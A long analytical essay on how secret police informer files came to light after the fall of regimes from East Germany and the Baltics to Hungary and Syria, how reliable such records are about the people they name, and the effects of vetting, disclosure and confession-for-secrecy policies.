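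It is still unclear how many records Assad's officials burned and how many looters later took. The new government has said it will investigate the old regime's actions, but serious work to document them had not begun by late 2025. Some papers were kept outside government offices. Haberler's *BBC bir telefon defteriyle Esad'ın istihbarat şefine nasıl ulaştı?* (2026), a Turkish version of a BBC report, describes armed men in uniform going through designer clothes and documents in an abandoned luxury flat in Damascus. A telephone book helped the BBC trace Assad's intelligence chief.

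The largest publication so far is the Damascus Dossier of December 2025. The German broadcaster NDR obtained more than 134,000 intelligence files and shared them with ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists. The files date from the mid-1990s to December 2024 and total about 243 gigabytes. The two organisations and 24 media partners spent over eight months analysing them.

A different source gave NDR more than 70,000 further files and photographs. Over 33,000 of the photographs show the bodies of more than 10,200 prisoners who died mainly between 2015 and 2024. According to ICIJ, the source had been in charge of preserving such evidence for the regime. The New Arab's *Damascus Dossier details mass prison killings, outrages families of Syrian detainees* reports that the United Nations institution that searches for missing Syrians is reviewing the dossier and says its priority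 is to inform the families directly.

There is less material about informers. Kurdistan 24's *Leaked files expose Assad regime's covert network of agents, operations* (2024) reported within three weeks of Assad's fall that HTS had found files on covert cells all over Syria, with informers inside public institutions. The files behind the Damascus Dossier include the names of former intelligence staff, who were employees rather than recruited informers. The intelligence services also used people whose position was no secret. The Irish Times' *Inside Assad's surveillance state* (2025) describes officers visiting the office of a *mukhtar*, the local official of a Damascus neighbourhood, whose neighbours could probably have suspected even without a file that he talked to the officers.

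One family's story shows how little a name in these files may prove. In 2020 Assad's security forces arrested an imam, who died in an underground prison. Documents found by the *Wall Street Journal* suggest that a distant cousin had given the imam's name under interrogation. The cousin insists that he did not, even under torture. His relatives do not believe him and have not spoken to him for years. They began shunning him long before anyone outside the intelligence services could read the file. Even if the document is accurate, it describes a prisoner who gave way under torture, not an informer who reported to a handler for money or a career.

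None of these reports documents an attack on an informer whom the files had exposed. This is weak evidence that no such attacks happened, because people in a country just out of a civil war could kill a suspected informer without leaving any sign of how they chose him. The authorities are making arrests. In September 2026 security forces detained a father and son whom they accuse of spying for the old regime's security services, according to the state news agency report *Suriye’de Casusluk Operasyonu* (Knesawi, 2026). It is unclear whether captured files led to them. Syria in Transition's *Syria’s Lucifer effect* notes that courts have also issued the first verdicts against senior officials of the old regime. Those officials' positions, however, were already public.

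An index of all of Assad's informers may not exist. He had several intelligence services, which spied on one another as well as on the public, and they would have had little reason to share their sources. If there is no index, investigators will have to collect names from each branch's reports. That would take years, but the names would come with some evidence.

### Four conditions

Four conditions help explain why only some collapses exposed a network: whether a successor service survived, how much time the officers had to destroy their records, who reached the building first, and whether a copy existed elsewhere.

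| Network | Successor service | Time to destroy | Who took the building | Copy elsewhere | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stasi informers | None | About a month in the districts | Citizens | Some microfilm | Most files, open by law from 1991 |
| HVA agents | None | About seven months, with permission | Citizens, who let the officers go on | The CIA's film | Most agents, to investigators from 1993 |
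| KGB agents abroad | SVR | No need | No outsiders | Mitrokhin's and Vassiliev's notes | Mostly old cases |
| KGB recruits in Latvia | None in Latvia | Over a year to remove files, days at the end | Latvian authorities | Probably in Russia | Names in 2018, few reports |
| KGB recruits in Estonia and Lithuania | None there | The same | Local authorities, after officers had burned files | Probably in Russia | Few recent names |
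| Assad's informers | None of his services | Days at most | Rebels, then journalists | Leaked data | Scattered reports and names |

Whether a successor service survives seems to matter most in determining whether a network is exposed. The SVR did not have to shred anything or keep a crowd out, and by keeping its files closed it has probably protected more agents than the HVA did by shredding its own. Ukraine is a partial exception, since its security service kept the files but a later government opened them.

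Where no successor service survived, a few days could make a great difference. The KGB was clearing out its offices in all three Baltic states in the same months, and it had removed or destroyed many files in each. Only Latvia ended up with a usable index of recent recruits, because its authorities got to the cards before the officers could burn them, though luck probably played a part too.

The HVA had plenty of time to destroy its files, but its agents were still exposed because a copy of the index was already elsewhere. A copy can reveal agents' names even if the originals are shredded or the service survives, but whoever holds it decides who learns them. The CIA shared its film with allies first, Vassiliev's notebooks went to historians, and Russian intelligence may still be able to learn from the files in Moscow which Latvians once worked for the KGB.

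The table can't show how often collapses expose networks. It contains only six cases, all of which became known because something survived. If a service destroyed every card and no copy existed, its recruits would have stayed hidden, and historians might not know the network had existed.

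## How far can a file be trusted about the person it names?

A genuine secret police record can still mislead readers about the person it names. Officers wrote for colleagues who already knew what an entry meant, and they registered targets, prospects and relatives as well as recruits. Only about one card in fifty in Rosenholz is for a West German agent. Officers also had reasons to make their work look better than it was, and when a regime was falling they tended to destroy the most important files first. People who later copied and published the records sometimes added mistakes.

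### The wrong brother

In 2000 Finland's security police, Supo, received about fifty names from the HVA's index. Registration number XV 11/69 belonged to a case code-named "Pekka", which the HVA had opened in January 1969. Supo took "Pekka" to be Alpo Rusi, a diplomat who had advised President Martti Ahtisaari, and its suspicions became public in 2002. According to *The “Rosenholz-Archives” Myth and Reality*, Supo had misread the registration and accused Rusi without first asking experts on the HVA's records. The case probably concerned his older brother.

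The same article calls the brother Jussi, but his name was Jukka. He was a television journalist and the Finnish government's press secretary from 1968 to 1973. He reportedly confessed to passing documents to East Germany and the Soviet Union between 1973 and 1977.

Since several people could share one HVA number, a card for Alpo Rusi under XV 11/69 may have meant only that the HVA was interested in his brother. A statistical sheet could have distinguished the two men, but only a few hundred of those sheets concern citizens of Western countries other than West Germany, so there may not have been one for "Pekka".

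Rusi sued the Finnish state for 500,000 euros and won in November 2007, but he received at most a tenth of that sum. The exact amount is unclear because *The “Rosenholz-Archives” Myth and Reality* gives 20,000 euros in its text and 50,000 in a note. One figure may include something the other leaves out, such as legal costs.

### Hungary publishes its register

Hungary kept its secret police records largely closed for 36 years after communist rule ended. Researchers could use them, but others could see only records about themselves or close relatives. Péter Magyar, whose party won the April 2026 election, had promised to open them. On 4 November, the 70th anniversary of the Soviet invasion that crushed the 1956 uprising, the state security archive put about 60,000 names online in a public, searchable database called Nyitott Akták ("Open Files").

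The archive's director, Gergő Bendegúz Cseh, described the records in Infostart's *Már kereshetők az ügynökakták* (2026). Gaál's *Hungary Publishes Communist-Era Informant Files Online* (2026) gives the timetable for the rest.

| Record | What it contains | Size |
|---|---|---|
| No. 6 card | Personal details on the front; on the back, how and why the service recruited the person and when the connection ended | About 25,000 names |
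| B log | Registers of recruitment files, which survive only for 1957 to 1962 | About 25,000 names |
| H database | Personal details and code names, kept on magnetic tape from the 1970s | 55,000 to 58,000 names |
| B file | The recruitment file itself, with the handler's account of the recruit's career | More than 9,000 files, due by 25 February 2027 |

The first three contain over 100,000 entries, but many people appear in more than one of them. None includes the reports that informers wrote.

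### 164 people on the wrong side

The site listed Sándor Lezsák, who hosted the 1987 meeting in Lakitelek that led to the Hungarian Democratic Forum, an opposition movement, and was later deputy speaker of parliament. 444's *Újra átnézik, nem volt-e másoknál is hiba az állambiztonsági adatbázisban* (2026) notes that he was the only nationally known politician in the database whom historians had not already linked to the secret police. That evening he protested that he had never been an informer and that the service had in fact watched him. The archive checked, found that he was right and removed his entry by the next morning.

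The secret police had recorded him correctly. On the tapes, a two-digit code shows each person's relation to the service: 04 for an active recruit, 07 for one it had dropped and 05 for someone its recruits reported on. Lezsák had a 05. Haász (2026), in *Összesen 164 embert tüntettek fel valótlanul ügynökként*, reports the director's explanation of what went wrong:

1. On 5 October the archive received the tape data from another government office as a spreadsheet, with each person's name, birthplace, address and code run together in a single field.
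2. Staff used software to split the field into columns.
3. In 164 rows the code was not in its usual place, and the software put those people among the recruits.
4. The archive had checked the cards and logs several times, but it had no time to check the tapes before 4 November.

The archive at first thought that Lezsák's case was unique, but by the afternoon of 5 November it had found about 160 more. The 164 entries are only about 0.3 per cent of the names on the tapes, but each wrongly listed someone the secret police had spied on as one of its spies. As 444 points out, Lezsák's entry had no code, unlike the other published entries. If the other 163 wrong entries had the same gap, a search for empty fields would have found them all before publication.

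According to Magyar Nemzet's *Tiszás ügynökbotrány* (2026), Magyar publicly apologised to Lezsák and Cseh offered to resign. The head of the data protection authority, Attila Péterfalvi, announced an inquiry that will probably cover both the archive and the office that supplied the data. He also thinks Lezsák may be entitled to damages, as Világgazdaság's *Megtörte a csendet a NAV a Lakiteleki Népfőiskola ügyében* (2026) reports.

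The archive has deleted the false entries from its own site but cannot delete them from copies that other people made on the first day. Infostart's *Ügynökakták* (2026), a short news item, reports that the archive warned on 12 November that databases and analyses on other sites might be inaccurate. Little-known people among the 164 are worse off than Lezsák here, because few newspapers will report that the archive has cleared them.

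There could be more mistakes in February. The recruitment files sometimes run to 100 or 200 pages, and staff have to check every page to protect personal data. If the files average 100 pages, staff must check about 900,000 pages in three and a half months, or more than 8,000 a day.

### What a card proves

Even a correct entry in the right category proves less than most readers would assume. Cseh explained why in 2021, after a photograph of Katalin Karikó's No. 6 card spread online. Karikó is the biochemist whose research made mRNA vaccines possible. According to the card, counter-intelligence recruited her in 1978. She confirmed that she had signed, but said that she had never reported on or harmed anyone.

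In 24.hu's *Állambiztonsági levéltár főigazgató* (2021), Cseh points out that Hungarian law does not treat a No. 6 card as proof, because the card lacks the signature of the person it names. A handler could fill in a card for someone he had never recruited. The card also does not show what a real recruit did.

A card can, however, give a clue to whether a recruit supplied reports. When one did, the service collected the reports in a work file and wrote the file's number on the card. Karikó's card has no such number, and the archive has found no trace of one elsewhere. Cseh concluded that nothing in the archive contradicts her. The missing number is better evidence than a missing file would be, because officers destroyed a great many files, but if she had ever had a work file, its number should still be on her card.

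The historian Gábor Tabajdi gave a similar warning when the database opened, telling Infostart's *Ügynökakták* (2026) that officers might fill out cards even for failed recruitments. Some people with cards did nothing, while others gave information that could get someone hanged in the reprisals after 1956. The father of Zoltán Tarr, a minister in Magyar's government, has a card, but Tarr says his father also had a written certificate that he had done no work as an informer.

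### How officers improved their results

A handler's career depended partly on his recruits, so he had an interest in how they looked on paper. Many of the Hungarian cards give "patriotic grounds" as the basis for recruitment. Tabajdi explains that this was jargon for "voluntary" and had nothing to do with national feeling. Volunteers were easier to work with, and officers also liked to show that citizens cooperated freely as socialism grew stronger, so some of the people recorded as volunteers may have given in to threats.

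This also affects the categories on the cards. According to Origo's *Megrázó titkok az ügynökaktákban* (2026), the service's rules defined a "secret commissioner" as someone who cooperated out of conviction, and an "agent" as someone it had won over with money or compromising material. The label describes the motive the officer chose to record. It does not show how much the person reported. Someone who resisted for months could get the same label as someone who walked into the police station and offered to help.

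An officer could go further and invent a recruit. Stein Viksveen offers this as one explanation for the "Lanze" case in Norway. Such a fraud is hard to prove or rule out, since the officer wrote the file himself and was often the only person who claimed to have met the recruit. Payment receipts don't settle the matter if he could have kept the money. The best check is whether the reports contain something that only the supposed recruit could have known.

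### The people named

444's *Egykori MNB-elnököket, olimpiai bajnokokat, volt külügyminisztert és ismert kvízmestert is találtunk* (2026) and the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg (2026) list some of the best-known people in the database. The press had written about several of them years earlier.

| Person | Entry | Reply, or what the entry leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| János Martonyi, former foreign minister | Tape, "Magasdi", counter-intelligence | He has denied signing a declaration, writing reports or receiving any reward |
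| Zsigmond Járai, former finance minister | Tape, "Bihari", active recruit | He had already admitted that, after repeated pressure, he agreed to report on how people abroad saw Hungary |
| György Surányi, former central bank governor | Tape, "Otto", active recruit | The entry does not show when the service recruited him or whether he reported |
| András Patyi, constitutional judge | Card of August 1988, "Márton Kocsi", surveillance of young people | His court said that it could not ignore the card and would take a final position once the facts were clear |
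| Antonio De Blasio, former member of the European Parliament | Card of January 1985, "Antal Magas", when he was a teacher | The card does not show whether he cooperated |
| Károly Szita, mayor of Kaposvár | Card and tape, "Péter Krakus", 1980 to 1989, security of military sites | He denies having been an informer |

Infostart's *Sorra reagálnak az ismert emberek az ügynökaktákban felbukkant nevükre* (2026) reports that someone posted the allegation about Szita online from an internet café in December 2004. Szita says he went to the prosecutors, who found that somebody had manipulated the documents but could not establish who. The historian Krisztián Ungváry wrote in July 2005 that he regarded Szita and "Krakus" as the same man, based on the files then held by the National Security Office.

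The publication of the tape entry makes a late forgery a little less likely, because a forger who altered the card after 1990 would have had to alter the tape as well. But the two entries are not independent evidence of what Szita did, because both come from the same service. If an officer made a false statement about him in 1980, it may have been copied from one record to the other.

People have also tried to draw conclusions from who is missing. The former prime minister Viktor Orbán is not in the database. The day before it opened, he said that the secret services had tried to recruit him during his military service, and that he refused and they later watched him. His absence is consistent with this account but does not prove it. Péter Medgyessy, another former prime minister, is also missing, although his work for the communist services caused a scandal in 2002. He was an undercover officer,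 and a register of recruits would not normally include officers. A spelling mistake can also hide someone. The card of the former minister Tamás Suchman is under "Schuman", according to Infostart's *Ismerős és meglepő nevek és fedőnevek is vannak az ügynökaktákban* (2026).

### What the missing files would have shown

The Hungarian service lost records in the 1956 uprising, and many more disappeared in 1988 and 1989, as The Straits Times' *Hungary opens communist-era informer files in belated reckoning with Cold War past* reports. The government is also withholding the foreign intelligence branch's records. Magyar said publishing them could cause serious international problems.

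Historians estimate that 150,000 to 160,000 people worked for the Hungarian services as recruits between 1944 and 1990, so the database seems to cover somewhat more than a third of them. But Tabajdi puts the total for the period after 1956, when János Kádár came to power, at 56,000 to 60,000, which is close to the number of names released. If he is right, the database may include most of the later recruits, and the great majority of those missing worked for the service before 1956. The comparison is rough because the entries include failed recruitments.

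Uneven destruction of files distorts the record more than random loss would. Suppose a service has files on 1,000 recruits, 100 of them important. Its officers shred 90 of the files on important recruits and 360 of the others. Of the 550 files left, only 10 are on important recruits, so their share has fallen from 10 per cent to less than 2. A historian who knew only the surviving files would think the network had gathered mostly trivial information.

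The HVA cases that survive are mostly the least important. This is unfair to the minor recruits, who can end up answering in public for the whole network while the best sources remain unknown. The shredding also destroyed evidence that might have helped people, because a handler's note that someone had refused to cooperate, or had supplied only worthless information, usually went into the same folder as everything else.

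### Lists that mixed everyone together

People in Czechoslovakia and Poland had already published lists of names without the categories that explained them. In June 1992 Petr Cibulka, a former dissident, printed the names of about 160,000 alleged collaborators of the Czechoslovak secret police in his newspaper *Rudé krávo*. They included "candidates for secret collaboration", people an officer hoped to recruit, who might never have known about it. A 1991 law barred some of these candidates from public posts until the constitutional court struck down that part in November 1992. The Czech interior ministry's own list of collaborators, published in 2003, had only about 75,000 names.

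In early 2005 the journalist Bronisław Wildstein copied an index from the reading room of the Institute of National Remembrance, which holds Poland's secret police files, and passed it to colleagues. It soon appeared on the internet. The index had about 240,000 entries for officers, informers and people whom the secret police had only considered recruiting, and it did not distinguish between them. It also lacked dates of birth, so anyone who shared a name with an informer could fall under suspicion.

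Hungary published birthplaces and mothers' names, which help to tell people with the same name apart. It also meant to leave out the people the service had watched. The Polish index could be accurate as a finding aid and still mislead almost everyone who read it as a list of informers. Anyone who copied the index could have warned readers about what it contained, or checked the files before publishing the names, even if the public would have waited years for them without the leak, as Wildstein's defenders could argue.

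### How many informers did the Stasi have?

A German dispute about the number of informers also depends on how people are categorised. The records agency's count of about 173,000 informers inside East Germany comes from the Stasi's own statistics. Including the HVA's recruits, the usual total for 1989 is 189,000. The historian Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk argued in *Stasi konkret* (2013) that this was far too high and that about 109,000 was more realistic.

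Two groups account for most of the gap between 173,000 and 109,000. About 30,000 people provided flats or addresses for the Stasi's secret meetings and mail, and normally did not report. About 33,000 more were "societal collaborators for security", loyal citizens whom the Stasi used for less secret tasks, often in their workplaces.

The main argument for the higher count is that both groups knowingly helped the Stasi. Officers needed the flats to meet their informers safely. The argument for the lower count is that the public understands "informer" to mean someone who secretly reported on other people, and a pensioner who lent out her spare room may not have done that. The Stasi Records Act's test is whether a person agreed to supply information. Applying it would exclude most of the people who provided flats but keep the societal collaborators, since they did pass on information. That gives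 roughly 143,000, about midway between the two counts.

East Germany had about 16.4 million people, so the higher count means one informer for every 95 inhabitants, and the lower count means one for every 150. Neither count shows how many informers were useful to the Stasi. The dispute also doesn't settle any individual case, because the person with the spare room has the same card whichever total a historian accepts.

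### What historians and courts require

To show that a record makes someone an informer, an investigator has to answer several separate questions, and different papers answer them.

| Question | Evidence that can answer it |
|---|---|
| Is this the right person? | Birth date, mother's name and address, matched across separate indexes |
| Did they agree to work for the service? | A signed declaration, their own admission, a witness to the recruitment |
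| Did they report? | Reports in their handwriting, a work file, entries in a database of deliveries |
| Did they know who was receiving the information? | Signed receipts, instructions, evidence of secret meetings |
| What harm did they do? | The files of the people they reported on |

Evidence counts for more when it comes from people with no reason to agree. A card, a tape and a logbook may all repeat one officer's claim. A report in the victim's file, with details the victim can confirm, is much harder to dismiss. So is a recruit's admission, though recruits may admit to signing and keep quiet about the rest.

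Courts and historians can still reach different conclusions from the same evidence. The Hungarian service listed the Olympic water polo player György Kárpáti as an informer, code-named "Halasi", from 1962 to 1987. He sued after a newspaper exposed him in 2008. According to Index's *A levéltár nem zárol ügynökaktákat, csak betartja a törvényt* (2018), the court ruled that even his thick informer file was not proof, because he did not meet every part of the strict definition in a 2003 law. Latvian courts also cleared most of the people who came before them, but they often had only a card as evidence.

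The ruling that Kárpáti was not an informer also allowed him to close his data to researchers, and he did. When Ungváry asked for a copy of Kárpáti's card, the archive refused. Ungváry blamed the law's definition, but also complained that the archive applied the law too broadly. Cseh agreed that the definition was a problem, but said that nobody had managed to draft a better one and that this was the only such closure in twenty years.

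A court has good reason to require strict proof before the state or a newspaper can call someone an informer. But "not proven" under a legal definition does not mean that nothing happened, and a historian needs to see the file to judge what probably happened. In Kárpáti's case, the ruling protected his reputation but also prevented others from checking the service's claims about him.

The Hungarian recruitment files due in February should help show whether recruits agreed to inform and why. They may contain signed declarations, and handlers may have noted when a recruit refused or gave nothing. But the files record a recruit's career from the point of view of a handler who had an interest in a good result. To find out what an informer did, historians will still need his reports and the files of the people he reported on.

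## What happened to the people named and to those who read the files?

Two people who informed on their colleagues in much the same way in 1980 could have very different lives after 1990, depending on where they lived. In Latvia, anyone can now look up a recruit's card online, while in Lithuania a recruit who confessed in time may keep his secret until he dies. Governments that inherited secret police files have mostly chosen one of four policies.

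| Policy | Examples | What a recruit faces | Who can still threaten to expose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish all the names | Latvia from 2018, Hungary from 2026 | Anyone can find the name, including people they never reported on | Someone who knows details that the published records leave out |
| Open the files to those affected and vet officials | Germany | The people they reported on can learn their name, and some employers can ask | A former officer, if nobody has asked about them yet |
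| Keep the names of those who confess secret | Estonia, Lithuania | Secrecy if they confess by the deadline, possible publication if they don't | A foreign service with a copy of the file |
| Keep the files closed | Russia, Spain after Franco | Nothing, unless someone leaks the file | Anyone who has the file or a copy |

The effects of opening files depend on when it happens as well as on the policy. Historians think only about 10 per cent of the people in Hungary's new database are still alive, according to Adevărul's *„Trădători în fiecare familie”. Ungaria va dezvălui identitatea informatorilor din perioada comunistă*, which cites the *Guardian*. That is 5,000 to 6,000 people, so most of the consequences there fall on families. When Germany opened its files in 1992, many informers still had jobs, sometimes alongside the people they had reported on.

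### Vetting in eastern Germany

When vetting showed that someone in a public post had worked for the Stasi, the employer decided what to do. Estimates of how many eastern Germans lost public jobs over Stasi ties run into the tens of thousands. These estimates are rough because ministries, school authorities and universities each decided their own cases, and some people resigned before anyone could dismiss them.

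Vetting treated informers unequally. A teacher who had informed on his neighbours could lose his job, while a plumber who had written the same reports had no public employer to check him. A defender of vetting could answer that its purpose is to protect public trust in schools and courts, not to punish informers, though it probably still felt like punishment to the teacher.

People could also lose their posts for later concealing their Stasi past. *How the Stasi archive handles potentially incriminating information* (Matthews, 2017) reports that Berlin's housing secretary resigned under pressure in January 2017 because he had not told an earlier employer that he had once been a Stasi cadet. Voters may have cared less by then. Before that year's federal election, newspapers looked into the Stasi pasts of candidates for the nationalist party Alternative for Germany, which still won 13 per cent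 of the vote.

### Secrecy in return for a confession

Estonia could not copy the German system because the KGB had removed its most sensitive files, so it asked people to come forward. A law that took effect on 28 March 1995 gave anyone who had served in or worked with the Soviet or Nazi German security services a year to confess to the Estonian Internal Security Service. The state would keep secret the names of those who confessed and publish the names of others it could identify.

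The aim was to protect the country from Russian intelligence. The Estonian Internal Security Service's *Disclosure of employees of security organisations* explains that foreign services could easily blackmail or re-recruit people with such a past. Someone who has confessed is harder to blackmail, because he can report the approach without telling the authorities anything new about himself. However, a Russian officer could still threaten to tell his neighbours.

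By 1 April 1996, 1,153 people had confessed. Between 1997 and 2009 the state published 647 other names, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Sõro v. Estonia* (2015). Almost two-thirds of these 1,800 people had confessed, but the total leaves out recruits who kept quiet and whom the service never identified. Recruits who guessed that their files had gone to Moscow had little reason to confess, and they were probably the ones Estonia most wanted to find.

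Mihhail Sõro, who brought the case, had been a KGB driver from 1980 to 1991, not a recruit, and had not confessed. In 2004 the state gazette published his name, his old job and his current employer, a bus company. He said that people called him an occupier and an informer and that he lost his job, although he was back at the same company by January 2007. An Estonian appeal court ruled that the state could not establish decades later whether a particular driver had only driven, and that Sõro could have avoided publication by confessing. In 2015 the European Court of Human Rights found that Estonia had violated his right to respect for his private life.

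A similar law took effect in Lithuania in February 2000, and 1,589 people confessed. The Lithuania Tribune reports an estimate, based on salvaged documents, of 118,000 secret collaborators between 1940 and 1991. Those who confessed were about 1.3 per cent of that total, but many of the others had died by 2000. Even if only a quarter of the collaborators were still alive, only about one in twenty of them confessed. An official told The Baltic Times for *KGB collaborators come out of the closet* that some who confessed were unsure whether they had collaborated, and that the state would have to prove a case in court before it named anyone who had stayed silent.

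When Lithuania's Genocide and Resistance Research Centre later published the names of KGB recruits, it warned that some had never worked for the KGB and had probably agreed only to get out of its building, according to Lithuania Tribune's *Lithuanian Genocide Centre published data on 620 former KGB agents*. The centre left out everyone who had confessed, so the list could include people who had signed under pressure and then done nothing, while omitting active informers who had confessed.

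The promise of secrecy originally ran for 15 years. In June 2015, shortly before it expired, the Lithuanian parliament extended it to 75 years, according to the public broadcaster LRT (2025). A confession still becomes public if the person seeks public office, such as by running for parliament or applying to become a judge. LRT's *Lithuanian PM backs proposal to disclose officials with KGB past* shows that the prime minister supports further disclosure.

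Elena Masnevaitė, a law lecturer at Vilnius University, told LRT (2025) that if the state now broke its promise of secrecy to those who confessed, people would have reason to doubt its word in general. Those who confessed are over 80 on average, according to the member of parliament Arvydas Anušauskas. Naming them would achieve little, and it would make it harder for the next government that offers secrecy in exchange for information to get any.

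### How a file could steer a politician

Blackmail is a concern beyond Estonia. Monika Nalepa, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, argues that an informer whose past stays secret can rise to high office and then has to obey whoever holds the file. When Péter Magyar, Hungary's prime minister, opened his country's records, he said that restricted access had allowed blackmail and pressure for decades, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary opens communist-era informer files* (2026).

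Nalepa's standard example is Lech Wałęsa, the trade union leader who became president of Poland in 1990, before the country had a vetting law. In 2016 the widow of Czesław Kiszczak, a former communist interior minister, produced a file her husband had kept at home. It contained evidence that Wałęsa had been an informer from 1970 to 1976, which Wałęsa denies. Kiszczak could have used the file against Wałęsa while he was president, but nobody has shown that he did.

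Ang and Nalepa (2019), in *Can Transitional Justice Improve the Quality of Representation in New Democracies?*, turn the argument into a game between two players:

1. A former informer wins office. His old handler has proof of his past with probability *π*. The politician knows *π* but not whether the proof exists.
2. The officer decides whether to demand a change of policy.
3. The politician decides how far to move. His voters want policy 0, the officer wants policy *a*, and the politician picks a point *x* between them.
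4. An officer with proof then decides whether to publish it, which costs the politician *F*. An officer who was bluffing pays a cost *c*, because nobody will believe him again.

The politician loses *x*² by moving a distance *x* away from what voters want. If he is sure that the proof exists, he will go as far as *x* = √*F*, beyond which he would rather face exposure. If officers make demands whether or not they have proof, he will go only as far as *x* = √(*πF*).

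The officer loses (*a* − *x*)². A bluff is therefore worthwhile if *a*² − (*a* − *x*)² is greater than *c*. An innocent politician might also give in to a bluff, because officers sometimes invented reports and he can't be sure what is in the archive.

For example, suppose that *a* = 1, *c* = 0.36, and vetting cuts the chance that the officer still has secret proof from a half to an eighth.

| | Exposure costs little (*F* = 0.01) | Exposure costs a lot (*F* = 0.72) |
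|---|---|---|
| Do officers without proof make demands? | No | Yes |
| Average shift in policy before vetting | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Average shift in policy after vetting | 0.0125 | 0.30 |

In the model, vetting removes three-quarters of the old officers' influence when exposure would do a former informer little harm, but only half when it would do great harm, because officers who no longer have proof keep bluffing. When the harm is in between, officers without proof bluff some of the time. The model implies that the more harshly voters judge former informers, the more power the old officers have over those informers.

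The model leaves out some things a real blackmailer would consider. In the model, the officer neither gains nor loses by publishing the file, although in practice he would lose his hold over the politician. The game also ends after one demand, whereas a real officer keeps the file and can make more demands later. Gonzalez-Ocantos (2024), in *The Knowns and Unknowns of Repression under Authoritarianism*, asks why blackmailers would want to influence policy at all. If they would accept money or a favour, a politician could give them that and still vote as his supporters wished.

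### The test in 84 countries

Nobody can observe blackmail that works, so Ang and Nalepa looked for its effects. They collected records of vetting in 84 countries that had become democracies since 1946. They counted each step that promoted vetting, such as submitting a bill or passing a law, as progressive, and each setback, such as a veto, as regressive. A country's severity score is the number of progressive steps divided by the total number of steps plus one. Four progressive steps and one regressive step give 4/6, or 0.67.

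They compared this score with an expert survey of political parties. The survey rates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much a party's members agree on policy and how much its policies matter to the party. If officers were blackmailing some of its members, the party should look less united.

Across 307 parties, those in countries with more severe vetting looked better on this measure. The difference between no vetting and the most severe vetting was about 0.17 points, after allowing for press freedom, the age of the democracy and each party's distance from the old ruling party. Press freedom may also help, since journalists can expose a bluff, but that result was weaker. The researchers expected blackmail to fade as voters forgot the old regime, but found no clear evidence that it did.

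Their accepted manuscript is inconsistent about political distance. In the abstract, blackmail increases as the officer and politician get closer politically. The main text has the opposite relationship, and the regression supports the main text, with parties further from the old ruling party scoring lower.

The severity score is crude. A single law with no setbacks scores 0.5, whether it covers ten ministers or a million officials. An obvious alternative explanation is that countries with well-organised parties are better at passing vetting laws. Ang and Nalepa reply that their statistical model estimates a separate baseline for each country, which should capture such differences. This is not convincing, because all parties in a country share one severity score, so the baselines can't separate the effect of vetting from everything else that makes Latvia different from Kenya.

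Nalepa's book *After Authoritarianism* (2022) applies the argument more widely. It distinguishes measures that reveal secret collaborators from purges, which remove people whose role everyone knew. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, sums up her advice as using transparency widely and purges sparingly, because purges deprive the state of expertise. The book draws on a dataset covering 1946 to 2016, which Bates, Cinar and Nalepa describe in *Accountability by Numbers*.

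In the review *After Authoritarianism*, Horne (2023) notes that truth commissions in the book's results are associated with less corruption and less power for former elites, while the effect of vetting is positive, neutral or negative depending on the statistical model. These results fit poorly with the blackmail theory, because truth commissions often name nobody, as Gonzalez-Ocantos points out, and a report that names nobody leaves the blackmailer's file as valuable as before.

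Horne also objects to how the data classify countries. For Bulgaria, they record a narrow purge under a law that mainly affected academics. But since 2006 a Bulgarian commission has also exposed tens of thousands of collaborators, from bankers to priests, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two measures.

The evidence that vetting improves politics by stopping blackmail is weak. It consists of a correlation between countries, and there is no documented case of a politician changing a vote to keep a file closed. The mechanism is still plausible, and a few politicians have probably faced blackmail threats.

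### People who left their files unread

Many East Germans did not want to know what was in their files, though people who debate opening files usually assume that victims do. By the end of 2020, nearly 2.17 million people had made a first application to see their Stasi file, and the archive found nothing in about two-fifths of cases. But in a representative survey of 2,317 people who had been adults in East Germany, only 277 of the 973 who thought there might be a file on them, or 28 per cent, had applied.

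These figures come from *Why people choose deliberate ignorance in times of societal transformation* (Hertwig and Ellerbrock, 2022). Hertwig, a psychologist, and Ellerbrock, a historian, wanted to find out why people had not applied to see their files. They appealed on radio and in newspapers for people who believed they had a file but had never applied, and 161 replied. Five took part in pilot interviews and 22 in interviews that averaged about two hours. The other 134, whose median age was 65, answered a survey at home that listed 15 reasons and let them choose as many as they liked.

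| Reason for not reading the file | Share of the 134 |
|---|---|
| The information is no longer relevant to my life | 78.4% |
| A colleague might turn out to have informed | 58.2% |
| A friend or relative might turn out to have informed | 54.5% |
| I might find it harder to trust people | 44.0% |
| Too much bureaucracy | 40.3% |
| I already know what is in it | 38.8% |
| It is wrong to see East Germany only in terms of the Stasi | 38.1% |
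| I might doubt my judgement of character | 30.6% |
| The information is not accurate | 29.1% |
| I would face difficult decisions | 27.6% |
| Others regretted reading theirs | 22.4% |
| I was a staunch citizen of East Germany | 21.6% |
| Most people around me have not read theirs | 14.9% |
| It would bring back memories of oppression | 14.2% |
| It would bring back memories of my own shameful behaviour | 8.2% |

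The most common answer, that the file was irrelevant, is probably not the whole truth. Of the 105 people who gave it, only one gave no other reason, and 73 also worried that someone close to them had informed. In the interviews, a man who kept insisting that his file was irrelevant also said that knowing what was in it could haunt a person for life and destroy friendships. Another had filled in the application forms more than once without sending them. He first blamed the bureaucracy, then said he did not want to read who had betrayed him, and the likely suspect was his former partner.

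One woman suspected her sister and feared a family quarrel. Like several others, she did not seem to have considered that the file might clear the person she suspected. Not reading it let her avoid a confrontation but left her with the suspicion.

Some had political reasons. A man who still felt loyal to East Germany refused to ask the new state's permission to see what he regarded as his own file. A former Stasi officer thought opening the files was the greatest crime committed after the fall of the Wall, because it had destroyed the lives of hard-working people.

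Hertwig and Ellerbrock do not claim that their volunteers represent everyone who has not read their file. People who never thought about the files are unlikely to answer a radio appeal about them, so the survey may make the choice look more deliberate than it usually is. None of the 22 interviewees reported prison or physical abuse, and people who had suffered these may feel a stronger need to know who was responsible. Some people also need time before they read their files. The archive received more than 100,000 requests in 2009, and its head, Marianne Birthler, said that many applicants had previously feared that reading would hurt too much, according to The Local's *Requests to see Stasi secret police files surge in Wall anniversary year*.

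### Harm, revenge and relief

The revenge killings that some people feared in 1990 did not happen. The Halle list contained thousands of names, and its best-known consequences were resignations and bitter arguments. Informers may still have faced threats, broken windows and lost customers, which would leave fewer traces than killings.

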